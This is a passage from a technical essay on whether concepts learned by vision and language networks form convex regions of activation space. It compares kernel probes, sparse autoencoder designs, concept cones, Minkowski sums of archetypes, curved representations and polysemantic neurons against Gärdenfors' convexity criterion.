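Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Concept Activation Regions* that a network can separate its classes with flat boundaries without separating other concepts that way. Their example is a network that tells tigers, zebras, lions and cows apart. Suppose tigers lie around (1, 1), zebras around (−1, −1), lions around (1, −1) and cows around (−1, 1). Each class has its own quarter of the plane, but no line separates the striped animals from the plain ones, because the point halfway between the tigers and the zebras, (0, 0), is also halfway between the lions and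 the cows.

Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore replaced the linear probe with a kernel, a function that measures how close two activations are. A point's score for "stripes" is its average closeness to the striped examples minus its average closeness to the plain ones. If closeness is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between two points, the score in the toy example is positive exactly where both coordinates have the same sign. The "stripes" region is then two opposite quarters of the plane, so it isn't convex. In practice, they used a support vector classifier, which gives a similar result but stores only some of the examples.

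They tested this on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and 200 species of birds. The kernel classifiers recognised concepts in new examples substantially better than linear probes did, especially in later layers, and showed more accurately which classes have which concepts. For birds, the share of a species inside a concept's region correlated at 0.86 with the share that people had labelled with the concept. The standard score based on concept vectors reached only 0.52, and it associated American crows with yellow wings. This comparison favours the kernel method, because the standard score measures how often a small step along the concept vector makes the network more confident in the class, rather than how many members of the class have the concept.

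The kernel's advantage shows that many concepts don't fill half-spaces, but they may still be convex. For example, a disc is convex, but no line can separate a concept that occupies a disc from other concepts that surround it. To test convexity, one could compare the kernel classifier with a classifier that can fit any convex region, such as by overlapping many half-spaces. If the kernel classifier still did better on new images, that would be evidence against convexity.

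### Sparse autoencoders

A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it finds only concepts that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels. In the standard design, it turns an activation x into the strengths of many features:

zₖ = max(0, wₖ·x + bₖ)

It then rebuilds the activation as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … plus a constant, where dₖ is the direction for feature k. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the use of many features at once. Researchers hope that each feature then corresponds to one concept.

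Feature k is active when wₖ·x + bₖ is positive, so the inputs x that activate it form a half-space. The same is true for JumpReLU, a variant of ReLU in which the feature stays at zero until wₖ·x + bₖ passes a threshold.

The TopK design instead keeps only the k largest inputs and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, a feature is on where its input is positive and larger than all the others, which is a convex region. With k = 2, the region may not be convex. Suppose three features have inputs 2, 5 and 1 for one image and 2, 1 and 5 for another. The first feature is among the top two for both images. But because the inputs are weighted sums, they are 2, 3 and 3 at the midpoint, where the first feature is off.

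### An autoencoder's design limits what it can find

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues argue in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that each design finds only concepts whose regions match the shapes its features can take. They tested this on six round clusters of points in the plane, each standing for one concept. The clusters were 60 degrees apart around the origin and alternately 1 and 3 units from it. The three far clusters form a triangle around the near ones, so any half-plane that contains a near cluster also contains at least one far cluster.

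The F1 score measures how well a feature matches a cluster. It combines the share of the feature's points that belong to the cluster with the share of the cluster's points that the feature detects, and a perfect score is 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 for a far cluster but no more than 0.5 for a near one. The near cluster is a small round patch, the kind of region Gärdenfors expects for a natural concept. A standard autoencoder can therefore miss a concept that passes the convexity test.

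TopK has a different weakness, because it uses the same number of features for every input. In another experiment, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so a k that suits a simple concept is too small for a complex one.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE, which gives each feature a prototype wₖ and bases the feature's strength on the squared distance from x to that prototype. The strengths add up to 1, and a feature whose prototype is much further from x than the others gets a strength of zero. SpaDE scored 1 for both the near and the far clusters.

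SpaDE is close to the nearest-prototype rule behind Gärdenfors' argument, and its regions are always convex too. Feature k is on exactly where

max(0, |x − wₖ|² − |x − w₁|²) + max(0, |x − wₖ|² − |x − w₂|²) + … < 1/λ

where λ is a positive number that training adjusts. The term |x|² cancels in each difference, as it did for Voronoi cells, so each difference is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x plus a constant. Along a straight line, the larger of zero and such a sum never rises above the average of its values at the two ends, weighted by position. The same goes for the total. So if two points satisfy the condition, every point between them does too.

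For example, if the prototypes are at 0 and 3 on a line and λ is 1, one feature is active for points below about 1.67 and the other for points above about 1.33. These regions are the two Voronoi cells, extended slightly so that they overlap.

On activations from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, SpaDE's features matched the classes of a ten-class subset of ImageNet better than the other designs' features did. Some matched their class perfectly, including those for gas pumps and French horns. This is better evidence of convexity than a perfect probe, because nobody trained the features to separate the classes. There were only 200 features to choose from, so one was unlikely to match a class this well by luck. But a class with a lower F1 score could be either non-convex or convex but split between several features.

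Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that SpaDE is the best design for every purpose. It assumes that distance separates the concepts, and it can split one concept into many small pieces. They also studied only concepts that exclude each other, such as "tench" and "gas pump", rather than ones that overlap, such as "red" and "round".

### Concept cones

An autoencoder's feature strengths are never negative, so the activations its features can rebuild together are, apart from a constant, sums of their directions with weights of zero or more. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, call the set of all such sums a concept cone. If the directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the cone contains (3, 1), which is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1), but not (1, 2), which would need a weight of −1 on (1, 0). Such a cone is always convex, because averaging two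 points averages their weights, and the average of two non-negative numbers isn't negative.

The same description fits concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts that people have labelled, such as a bird's wing colour, and then use only these predictions to name the class. Rocchi and colleagues suggest using the labelled concepts to check an autoencoder. If it has found sensible features, a few of them should combine to give each labelled concept's direction. They call the extent to which this succeeds coverage. They also measured how much of the variance in the bottleneck model's concept scores a linear map could predict from the autoencoder's features. These are the ImageNet results for trained TopK autoencoders and for untrained ones with random weights:

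| Network | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | Variance predicted, trained | Variance predicted, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17% | 87% | 71% | 32% |
| ViT | 1% | 91% | 76% | 20% |
| DINOv2 | 1% | 87% | 77% | 27% |

The random autoencoders had much higher coverage, although their features predicted far less. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that coverage alone can be misleading.

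Cover's formula helps explain why. The cone generated by a set of directions fills the whole space unless all the directions lie on one side of some plane through the origin. If each direction is equally likely to point one way or the opposite way, the formula gives the probability that they all lie on one side. This probability is exactly one half when there are twice as many directions as dimensions, as in this experiment. A random cone therefore has about an even chance of containing every possible concept, even an arbitrary one such as "taken on a Tuesday". Its measured coverage stays below 100% partly because the measure penalises large weights.

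This also affects the comparison between designs. On photographs of birds, standard ReLU autoencoders for DINOv2 had a coverage of 75%, compared with 14% for TopK. Rocchi and colleagues count this in favour of the ReLU design, but a random TopK autoencoder reached 74%. The ReLU features also predicted 94% of the variance in the concept scores, compared with 86% for the TopK features, which is stronger evidence for the ReLU design.

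### What these methods can say about convexity

| Method | Where the concept is present | Can the region be non-convex? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe or concept vector | half-space | no |
| Autoencoder with ReLU or JumpReLU | half-space | no |
| TopK autoencoder, k = 1 | where one input is positive and the largest | no |
| TopK autoencoder, k of 2 or more | several wedges joined together | yes |
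| SpaDE | neighbourhood of a prototype | no |
| Kernel classifier | one or more clusters of any shape | yes |

If a method can return only convex regions, the shape of its regions can't test Gärdenfors' criterion.

How well the regions fit new images is more informative. If a half-space correctly sorts nearly all new images of a concept, then a convex region describes the concept well, at least where there are images. If it sorts them badly, the concept may be non-convex, convex but surrounded by others, or missing from the network. A kernel classifier or a TopK autoencoder can return a non-convex region, whose convexity a researcher could then calculate. But kernel classifiers can fit noise in the examples, so an irregular boundary isn't evidence against convexity unless it reappears with a different set of images.

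The convexity scores of Tětková and colleagues avoid much of this problem because they are computed without fitting a region of a fixed shape. The problem remains when the labels come from a linear classifier and convexity is measured in the layer that classifier takes as input.

### Archetypes and Minkowski sums

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that if concepts are directions, the activations a method can rebuild form a cone, which extends without limit. If concepts are points, as Gärdenfors' prototypes are, the activations form a convex hull, which is bounded.

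The corners of such a hull are called archetypes. Archetypal analysis, a statistical method from 1994, looks for extreme points in a dataset whose weighted averages reproduce the other examples, as *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the possible averages of three archetypes fill a triangle.

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues propose that vision transformers combine several hulls of this kind. They call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, which is the set of all points formed by adding one point from each of several regions. In their example, the activation for an image patch might represent a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. The activation is the sum of weighted averages, one from each contributing group of archetypes,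 and only a few of the many groups contribute to any one patch.

Suppose the animal archetypes are rabbit at (0, 0) and fox at (4, 0), and the colour archetypes are brown at (0, 1) and white at (0, 3). A patch that is three-quarters rabbit and one-quarter fox has an animal component of (1, 0). If it is also half brown and half white, its colour component is (0, 2), and its activation is the sum, (1, 2). The possible activations fill a rectangle 4 units wide and 2 units high.

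The groups of archetypes resemble Gärdenfors' domains, so the hypothesis is closer to Criterion C than a single region in the whole activation space would be. But Gärdenfors' prototypes are typical instances, usually near the middle of a concept, while archetypes are extreme cases at the corners of a hull. The archetype for "rabbit" would be the most rabbit-like patch possible, which may not be the most typical one. The full Minkowski sum also includes every combination, even green fluffy rabbits. If some combinations never occur, the real activations fill only part of the sum, and that part may not be convex. Criterion C has the same difficulty with the sizes and weights of apples.

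The hypothesis also doesn't give an independent test of whether "rabbit" is convex. The hull of animals contains every mixture of animals, so we need a rule for which mixtures count as rabbits. If, for example, we require the weight on the rabbit archetype to be more than one half, the rabbit region is convex wherever the archetypes are, because averaging two patches averages their weights.

### Why attention produces sums of hulls

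The main theoretical argument for the hypothesis comes from attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different patches. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel. For every patch j, a head computes a value vector vⱼ and a score sⱼ, which says how relevant that patch is to the one the head is updating. Softmax, as in a classifier, turns the scores into positive weights α₁, α₂ and so on, which add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors:

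y = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

The output therefore always lies in the convex hull of the value vectors. For example, if the value vectors are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the output is (1, 1), which is inside the triangle they form.

Each head's output then goes through a linear map, which moves the corners of the hull but doesn't change the weights. The layer adds the results, so the total always lies in the Minkowski sum of the mapped hulls. For example, if one head contributes (1, 1) and another contributes (2, 1), the total is (3, 2).

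This proof is correct, but it gives the hypothesis little support. It holds even for an untrained transformer with random weights, so it can't show that the hulls correspond to anything people would recognise. The value vectors also differ between images, while the hypothesis requires archetypes such as "brown" that stay the same across images. Even if each image's activations lay in a convex region, the union of these regions might not be convex.

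The proof also doesn't show that DINOv2's outputs fill the whole sum. Fel, Wang and colleagues prove this only for heads that can produce every possible set of weights. The heads in the version of DINOv2 that they studied can't, because the model represents an image with 261 vectors (one for each of 256 patches and five for the image as a whole), and each head calculates its 261 scores from a query of only 64 numbers. The outputs may therefore fill only part of the sum, and that part might not be convex.

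The rest of the transformer layer adds the patch's previous activation to the attention output and passes the result through a small non-linear network, which can bend straight lines.

### The evidence from DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues began with the linear representation hypothesis. They trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features on DINOv2's activations. About eight features were active for each patch, and the autoencoder explained more than 88% of the variance. But the features didn't fit the hypothesis very well. Their directions were less spread out than random ones, and some pairs, such as those for white and black shirts, pointed in nearly opposite directions. Three features that represented position were active across the entire dataset. The patches of a single image also formed smooth, connected, low-dimensional sets, even after the researchers removed positional information.

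They then looked for signs of Minkowski sums and found three:

1. Straight lines between two patches' activations quickly moved away from the real activations, while shortest paths through a nearest-neighbour graph stayed close to them.
2. With about 10 archetypes for each image, archetypal analysis rebuilt the activations at least as accurately as the autoencoder did.
3. The archetypes fell into groups that tended to be active together, as they would if each group represented a different kind of quality.

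The result about paths is weaker support than it may seem. If the activations densely filled a convex region, straight lines between them would stay close to the data. Fel, Wang and colleagues explain the detours as paths along the faces of the hulls, but activations on a curved surface would produce the same pattern. The graph paths also stay close to the data partly by construction, since every corner of a path is a real activation. The result fits graph convexity better than Euclidean convexity.

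Archetypal analysis can choose new archetypes for each image, while the autoencoder has to use the same 32,000 features for all images. This flexibility makes the comparison with the autoencoder less impressive than it first seems, although archetypal analysis is more constrained in other ways. Every archetype has to be an average of real activations, and every reconstructed activation has to lie inside the archetypes' hull, where random points in 768 dimensions would almost never fall.

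Ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions, so the result may be good mainly because each image's activations vary in few dimensions. To check this, one could compare the archetypes with the best nine-dimensional flat space for each image. The flat space can't do worse, because it can contain the archetypes' whole convex hull. If the archetypes did nearly as well, the activations would nearly fill a convex shape with at most ten corners. If they did much worse, the low number of dimensions would explain most of the result.

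The groups of archetypes are hard to judge without a comparison, because sorting archetypes by cluster tends to produce visible groups even in random data. Repeating the analysis with shuffled weights would help.

Fel, Wang and colleagues call their results "compatible evidence, not proof" and note that other geometries could produce the same patterns. They studied only one model and don't claim to have refuted the linear representation hypothesis.

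The two hypotheses make different predictions about steering, which means changing an activation to make a concept stronger. If "rabbit" is a direction, moving further along it should keep making the activation more rabbit-like, whereas if "rabbit" is an archetype, the effect should peak when the activation reaches it and then decline. Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest archetypes could explain why steering often stops working, or backfires, when researchers push too far. But a large enough push in any direction takes an activation outside the range the network normally handles, so the decline alone doesn't favour archetypes. A better test would be whether the effect peaks at the archetype's position, as estimated beforehand from other images.

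### One region, many possible parts

Even if the hypothesis is true, we can't generally work out the hulls from one layer's activations, because different hulls can have the same Minkowski sum. Take the hexagon with corners at (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2), (0, 2) and (0, 1). It is the sum of two triangles:

- triangle A, with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1)
- triangle B, with corners (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0)

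It is also the sum of three line segments:

- segment C, from (0, 0) to (1, 0)
- segment D, from (0, 0) to (0, 1)
- segment E, from (1, 0) to (0, 1)

Both versions give all six corners:

| Corner | From the triangles (A + B) | From the segments (C + D + E) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) + (1, 0) | (0, 0) + (0, 0) + (1, 0) |
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) + (1, 0) | (1, 0) + (0, 0) + (1, 0) |
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) + (1, 1) | (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (1, 0) |
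| (1, 2) | (0, 1) + (1, 1) | (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (0, 1) |
| (0, 2) | (0, 1) + (0, 1) | (0, 0) + (0, 1) + (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) + (0, 1) | (0, 0) + (0, 0) + (0, 1) |

One triangle might represent three animals and the other three colours. The segments might represent scales from left to right, near to far and dark to bright. A researcher who saw only that the activations filled the hexagon couldn't tell which description was right, even though the two descriptions would lead people to expect quite different things from the network.

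Even if we knew the triangles, we couldn't always identify the animal and colour from an activation. The centre of the hexagon, (1, 1), is the sum of (0, 0) and (1, 1), of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and of (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it could represent any of three pairs of animal and colour.

This second problem disappears if each hull has its own dimensions, as in the rectangle of rabbits and foxes, where the horizontal position depends only on the animal and the vertical position only on the colour. Uselis and colleagues found this kind of separation to some extent in real networks. But even a rectangle doesn't have a unique set of parts because, as Fel, Wang and colleagues point out, we can split each side into shorter segments in infinitely many ways. A horizontal side of 4 units might be one quality with a range of 4, or two qualities with ranges of 1 and 3 that point the same way.

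Gärdenfors' Criterion P is about a single domain. We can measure whether a region of the full activation space is convex without knowing which domains it represents, but we can't check whether "brown" is convex within the colour domain until we know which part of the activation represents colour.

Fel, Wang and colleagues suggest using attention weights and the activations from earlier layers, where the parts may still be separate. If two heads had produced the hexagon, recording their outputs separately would reveal the two triangles. But one head might mix colour with texture, or several heads might together represent colour. People would still have to look at the images near each archetype and judge whether those images share a quality.

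## Curved, distributed and disjunctive representations

A convexity test can misjudge whether a concept is interpretable, even when the test's setup doesn't guarantee the result. It may reject a concept that people understand because the network represents it along a curve, or because the concept is defined with "or" or "not". It accepts the region where a single neuron fires, even if the neuron responds to unrelated things. Some of what a network learns isn't a region of activation space, so the test doesn't apply to it.

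### A ring of hues

Suppose a layer represents hue as a ring, with hue θ at (cos θ, sin θ). Red is at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at −120. The arc from −120 to 120 degrees contains every hue except the blue-greens, which is an easy concept to understand. Its ends are at (−0.5, −0.87) and (−0.5, 0.87). Their midpoint, (−0.5, 0), lies in the direction of 180 degrees, in the middle of the blue-greens. If the network computes hue from the angle, the midpoint is outside the concept, so the convexity test wrongly rejects the concept.

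The arc is also the part of the ring where the first coordinate is at least −0.5. If the next layer uses that coordinate to identify the concept, the concept's region is a half-plane, which is convex and contains the midpoint. A network that uses the angle and one that uses the first coordinate classify every image on the ring the same way and differ only on points inside it. Whether the concept is convex in the Euclidean sense therefore depends on activations that no photograph produces.

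The graph score uses only points on the ring, but averaging can hide the problem. Suppose there is an image every 10 degrees, joined to its two neighbors. The shortest path from 110 to −110 degrees runs through the blue-greens, and only 2 of the 13 images between them belong to the concept. But few pairs have a shortest path through the blue-greens, so the average share over all 300 pairs is still about 94%.

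### Curves in a language model

Real networks do contain rings. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* examined layer 19 activations in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences that differed mainly in one value, such as a day of the week or the numerical code of a colour. After principal component analysis, the days formed a circle, temperatures and ages formed lines, and years formed a helix. About 900 colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it.

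These shapes affect the model's output. In the study, the probabilities of the model's next words changed smoothly when an activation was moved in small steps from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday.

The study then examined how sparse autoencoders represent such a curve. In the ideal case, which it calls capture, a few features span the flat space that contains the curve, and the same features are active all along it. Otherwise the features tile the curve, each covering only a stretch of it. For example, three features that point towards 0, 120 and 240 degrees can reconstruct every hue on a ring. A hue of 60 degrees is the sum of the features at 0 and 120. The ring can't be identified from any one of these features.

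The study tested when capture happens using artificial data, in which each data point was made by adding together a few of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. Capture worked best when the autoencoder used about four features at a time. With fewer features, unrelated shapes had to share them, and with more, many features covered the same part of a shape.

The study trained five autoencoder designs on Llama, and all of them needed many more features to represent a curve than the curve had dimensions. Different autoencoders also learned different features, although the arrangement of points along a given curve was nearly the same across them. A researcher who tested features one at a time would therefore be testing arbitrary pieces of a concept, and every ReLU feature would pass because the region where it is active is a half-space, which is convex.

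Some of the features for years respond to the last digit. If the helix makes one turn per decade, the years ending in 7 lie along one side of it, and a flat boundary can separate them from the other years. "Years ending in 7" is then convex in activation space, although its members are ten years apart and a path along the helix from one to the next immediately leaves the concept.

### Blocks of directions in vision networks

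Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, looked for curved concepts in vision networks. Instead of single directions, their autoencoders learn blocks, which are small groups of directions that switch on and off together. Strengths within a block can be negative, so a block of two directions can reach every point of a ring around the origin. For each activation, the main design keeps the k blocks with the greatest length, where the length of a block with strengths z₁, z₂ and so on is

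√(z₁² + z₂² + …)

The length indicates how strongly the concept is present, and the position within the block indicates which variety of it is present.

The region where one of these blocks is active generally isn't convex, unlike the half-spaces of a standard autoencoder. In one of the three designs, a block switches on when its length exceeds a threshold, so the active region is everything outside a disc. If the threshold is 0.5, the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both activate the block, but their midpoint, (0, 0), doesn't. If the ring represents the orientation of a curved line, the midpoint between two opposite orientations represents no curve. The concept "a curve, at any orientation" therefore fails the Euclidean test, although anyone can understand it.

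Fel and colleagues first checked the method on artificial sums of known shapes. Their blocks explained 93% to 97% of the variance in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a standard TopK autoencoder.

The vision network DINOv3 has no known answer to compare with, so Fel and colleagues trained 288 autoencoders and calculated how many bits each needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Grouping directions into blocks saves bits because one label switches on several directions. With three directions per block, choosing 8 blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits, while choosing the same 24 directions individually out of 12,288 takes about 247. But larger blocks need more numbers to specify a position within them. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, and blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

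This is good evidence that single directions describe DINOv3's activations inefficiently, but not that its concepts are curved. A concept that takes two dimensions to describe could be a flat disc, which is convex, or a ring, which is not.

The clearest curved concept comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier with a well-known family of neurons that detect curved lines. Each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations, as does each feature of a standard autoencoder. A single block covered all orientations. Fel and colleagues traced the block's activity as they rotated an artificial curve through 360 degrees and found a closed loop more complex than a simple ring. One component goes round once per rotation and accounts for 59% of the variance, while others go round twice (18%) and three times (12%).

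These extra components affect what lies between two orientations. Suppose each component is a perfect circle, at right angles to the others, and take two curves, one tilted 60 degrees left of upright and the other 60 degrees right. We calculated that the point halfway between their activations is closest to the activations for curves tilted about 56 degrees either way, and much further from the activation for an upright curve. The straight line between the two activations doesn't pass through the activations for the orientations in between.

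Fel and colleagues found blocks for lighting in DINOv3. They rendered twelve objects, including a teapot and a cow, while moving a simulated sun around them, then searched for blocks that varied with the light. One block tracked how much sunlight reached the object, and another tracked the amount of cast shadow. Both were active for every object. The search used all twelve objects, so testing the blocks on new ones would strengthen the result. Still, "brightly lit" and "in shadow" are concepts a person could name and use to make predictions.

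Fel and colleagues also changed the activations of SDXL, an image-generation model, by moving along the points that a block occupies. For a block that represents pretzels, this produced various kinds of pretzel. The points formed a curved surface, and the researchers followed it because an arbitrary straight step could leave the range of activations that produce natural images.

The evidence that people can understand these blocks is mostly example images. In a block for cabbage and cauliflower, the images change smoothly from leaves to florets. The clicking and prediction tests that researchers have used for single features would also work for blocks, and could test whether people understand what a position within a block means.

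### What geodesic convexity and connectedness give up

One response to curved concepts is to weaken the test, by following shortest paths along the curve or by requiring only that the region is connected. The ring of hues shows how the three tests differ. In this table, the network reads hue from the angle, and the centre of the ring is grey:

| Concept | Euclidean convex? | Geodesically convex? | Connected? |
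|---|---|---|---|
| Hues from −60 to +60 degrees | yes | yes | yes |
| Every hue, but not grey | no | yes | yes |
| Hues from −120 to +120 degrees | no | no | yes |
| Hues within 30 degrees of red or of its opposite | no | no | no |

Under geodesic convexity, "every hue" now passes the test, but "everything except the blue-greens" still fails, because the shortest path around the ring from green to blue runs through the excluded hues. On a curve with two ends, such as a helix, geodesic convexity requires only that the concept have no gaps, which makes it as weak as the original criterion is on a single dimension.

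The main technical reason to care about straight lines also no longer applies when we follow the curve, because the next layer's weighted sums can rise and fall in any pattern along a curve.

If an activation is the sum of a point on a hue ring and a point on an orientation ring, the activations fill a surface shaped like a doughnut. Fel and colleagues point out that standard methods for finding curved surfaces recover only this joint surface, not the two rings. These methods include shortest-path methods like the one behind the graph score. A low graph score for "red" might therefore come from the way the network represents orientation.

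Requiring only connectedness weakens the criterion much more. Two separate clumps become connected if a thin thread joins them, so "green or orange" would pass if the network also included a single chain of shades between them. In two or more dimensions, everything outside a disc or ball is also connected. The class regions of the six ImageNet classifiers described earlier had no detectable holes, which is a stricter requirement than connectedness. Almost every class therefore passes the connectedness test, so we can't use it to choose between them.

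Geodesic convexity therefore seems a better fallback than connectedness for a curved concept, provided someone has isolated the curve and shown that the network uses it. Connectedness is useful mainly for finding concepts that consist of separate pieces.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

In a distributed representation, a region can pass the test without corresponding to any single concept. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Like any neuron's firing region, this neuron's is a half-space in the previous layer's activation space, and therefore convex, so it passes the Euclidean test perfectly.

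The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, which can be negative, and represents three concepts:

- cat: (0.87, 0.5)
- car: (−0.87, 0.5)
- flower: (0, −1)

To detect cats, a later neuron multiplies the layer's numbers by those for "cat" and adds the results. This gives 1 for a cat and −0.5 for a car or a flower, and ReLU turns the negative values into zero. The network can detect all three concepts this way, as long as they rarely occur together. If a cat and a car appear in the same picture, their sum is (0, 1), and the cat and car detectors each give 0.5 instead of 1.

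The second number is 0.5 for cats, 0.5 for cars and −1 for flowers. The region where it is above 0.25 is a half-plane that contains both cats and cars. The cat detector's region is also a half-plane. Both regions are convex, so convexity can't distinguish the direction that corresponds to a concept from the one that doesn't.

The graph score might do better here. If the cats and the cars form distant clusters in the previous layer, with other images between them, the shortest paths from cats to cars pass through images that don't activate the neuron. A low score would then show that the neuron responds to two separate kinds of image.

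Someone who knows that a neuron responds to either cats or cars can still predict when it will fire. Prediction becomes unreliable when a person has seen it respond only to cats, or when it responds to too many categories for anyone to remember. The convexity test wrongly suggests that there is a single concept to find.

A direction in activation space can be misleading too. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that made a language model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly Hewitt applied it. Two other trained vectors each produced one task, but their sum produced an unrelated one. The sum points in the same direction as the midpoint between the two vectors, so moving towards a mixture of two tasks led to a third. Because Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, the results show that such vectors can exist but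 not how common they are.

### Are neurons cleaner than they looked?

Several studies from late 2026 suggest that neurons responding to unrelated things are less common than researchers had thought. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same but retrained it with newer architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the retrained network 99% to 100% were.

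Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind. If superposition were the explanation, the small networks should have packed unrelated things together instead.

This is the most relevant evidence for vision networks, and it is encouraging, but it comes from one family of networks and relies on the judgement of someone who had studied that family for months. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. A fairer test would show other people a neuron's images and ask them to predict its response to new ones, as Zimmermann and colleagues did with older networks. The original InceptionV1 still has confusing neurons in its deep layers, so the result doesn't mean that every existing network is easy to interpret.

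The other evidence comes from a language model, Qwen3-32B. Cammarata looked separately at the positive and negative activations of each neuron and estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job.

Cammarata attributes much of the apparent confusion to how neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detects unrelated things. The convexity test would accept both this neuron and one that detects truly unrelated things.

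Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some had several unrelated roles. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This is a proper test of prediction, but the task is fairly easy, and a model rather than a person made the predictions.

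*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds the word "John" in both cases. Across the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That doesn't rule out neurons that add one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another.

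The John neuron shows a limit of testing regions of inputs. The inputs that make it fire look like an arbitrary union, and a person who saw only those might give up on interpreting it, but its effect on the output is simple. Convexity can't reveal that effect because it describes only the set of activations that make a neuron fire.

Readable neurons also don't make a network easy to understand as a whole. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each token (roughly, each word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Among the Gemma 3 models, the smallest needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%, but that was still about twenty times as many neurons. Even if every neuron had a good description, a person would have to combine a great many descriptions to explain a single prediction.

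Where superposition occurs in the network also matters for convexity. A transformer keeps a running total of activations, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its results. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons inside the layers, partly because compression is more necessary in the stream. The convexity scores for data2vec, BEiT and ViT were computed from activations between layers, which belong to the residual stream. A single coordinate of those spaces may therefore mix many concepts even if the neurons are free of superposition.

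### "Cat or car" and "not a dog"

Suppose "cat" and "car" each fill a convex region and other things lie between them. The concept "cat or car" is then the union of two separate regions, so it isn't convex. The concept "not a dog" covers everything outside the dog region. If the dog region is a ball, two points on opposite sides of it are both "not a dog", but their midpoint can be a dog, so this concept isn't convex either. People who know the words understand both concepts and can easily apply them to new photographs.

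Gärdenfors would be right to say that "cat or car" isn't a natural concept. No language needs a word for it, and knowing that something is a cat or a car tells us little else about it. The convexity criterion gives the wrong answer only if we use it to test interpretability. There may be a sensible reason for a network to combine unrelated classes. For example, a camera might send an alert for a person or a vehicle but not for a tree, and its operator could easily predict what sets it off.

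One could extend the criterion to disjunctive concepts by counting how many convex regions each concept needs. "Cat or car" needs two, while a random group of a thousand photographs might need hundreds. A concept would then count as understandable if it needs only a few regions and people understand each one. Counting regions works less well for negation. If the dog region is a cube, six half-spaces can cover everything outside it, but if it is a ball, no finite number of convex regions can. It would be simpler to describe "not a dog" as one region with one exception.

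A concept described with an "or" may still be convex in the network. In InceptionV1's curve block, for example, curves within 30 degrees of upright or of upside down occupy two opposite arcs of the simple ring. But one component of the block goes round twice for each full rotation of the curve, so it places upright and upside-down curves at the same point. In that component, a single flat boundary separates both groups from the rest. Fel and colleagues suggest that this is why some curve neurons respond equally to opposite orientations. A convexity test on the simple ring alone would reject this concept, even though it is a half-space in the full activation space.

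### Features that fire elsewhere

DINOv2 has features that seem to express a negation. *Into the Rabbit Hull* calls them "Elsewhere" concepts. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of these was among the three features that mattered most for recognising the class. When a picture contains a rabbit, the feature is active on patches across the rest of the image but not on the rabbit. Masking the rabbit turns the feature off in the background, so it means something like "there is a rabbit in this picture, but not here" rather than "grass" or "sky".

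The study didn't measure the shape of these concepts in activation space, but the autoencoder's design largely determines the shape of the region where such a feature is active. This autoencoder keeps the largest feature inputs across a batch of patches, so for a fixed cut-off, the patches that activate a feature lie in a half-space. Half-spaces are convex, so the "elsewhere" feature passes the convexity test for the same reason that a cat-or-car neuron does, even though "elsewhere" sounds like a concept that should fail.

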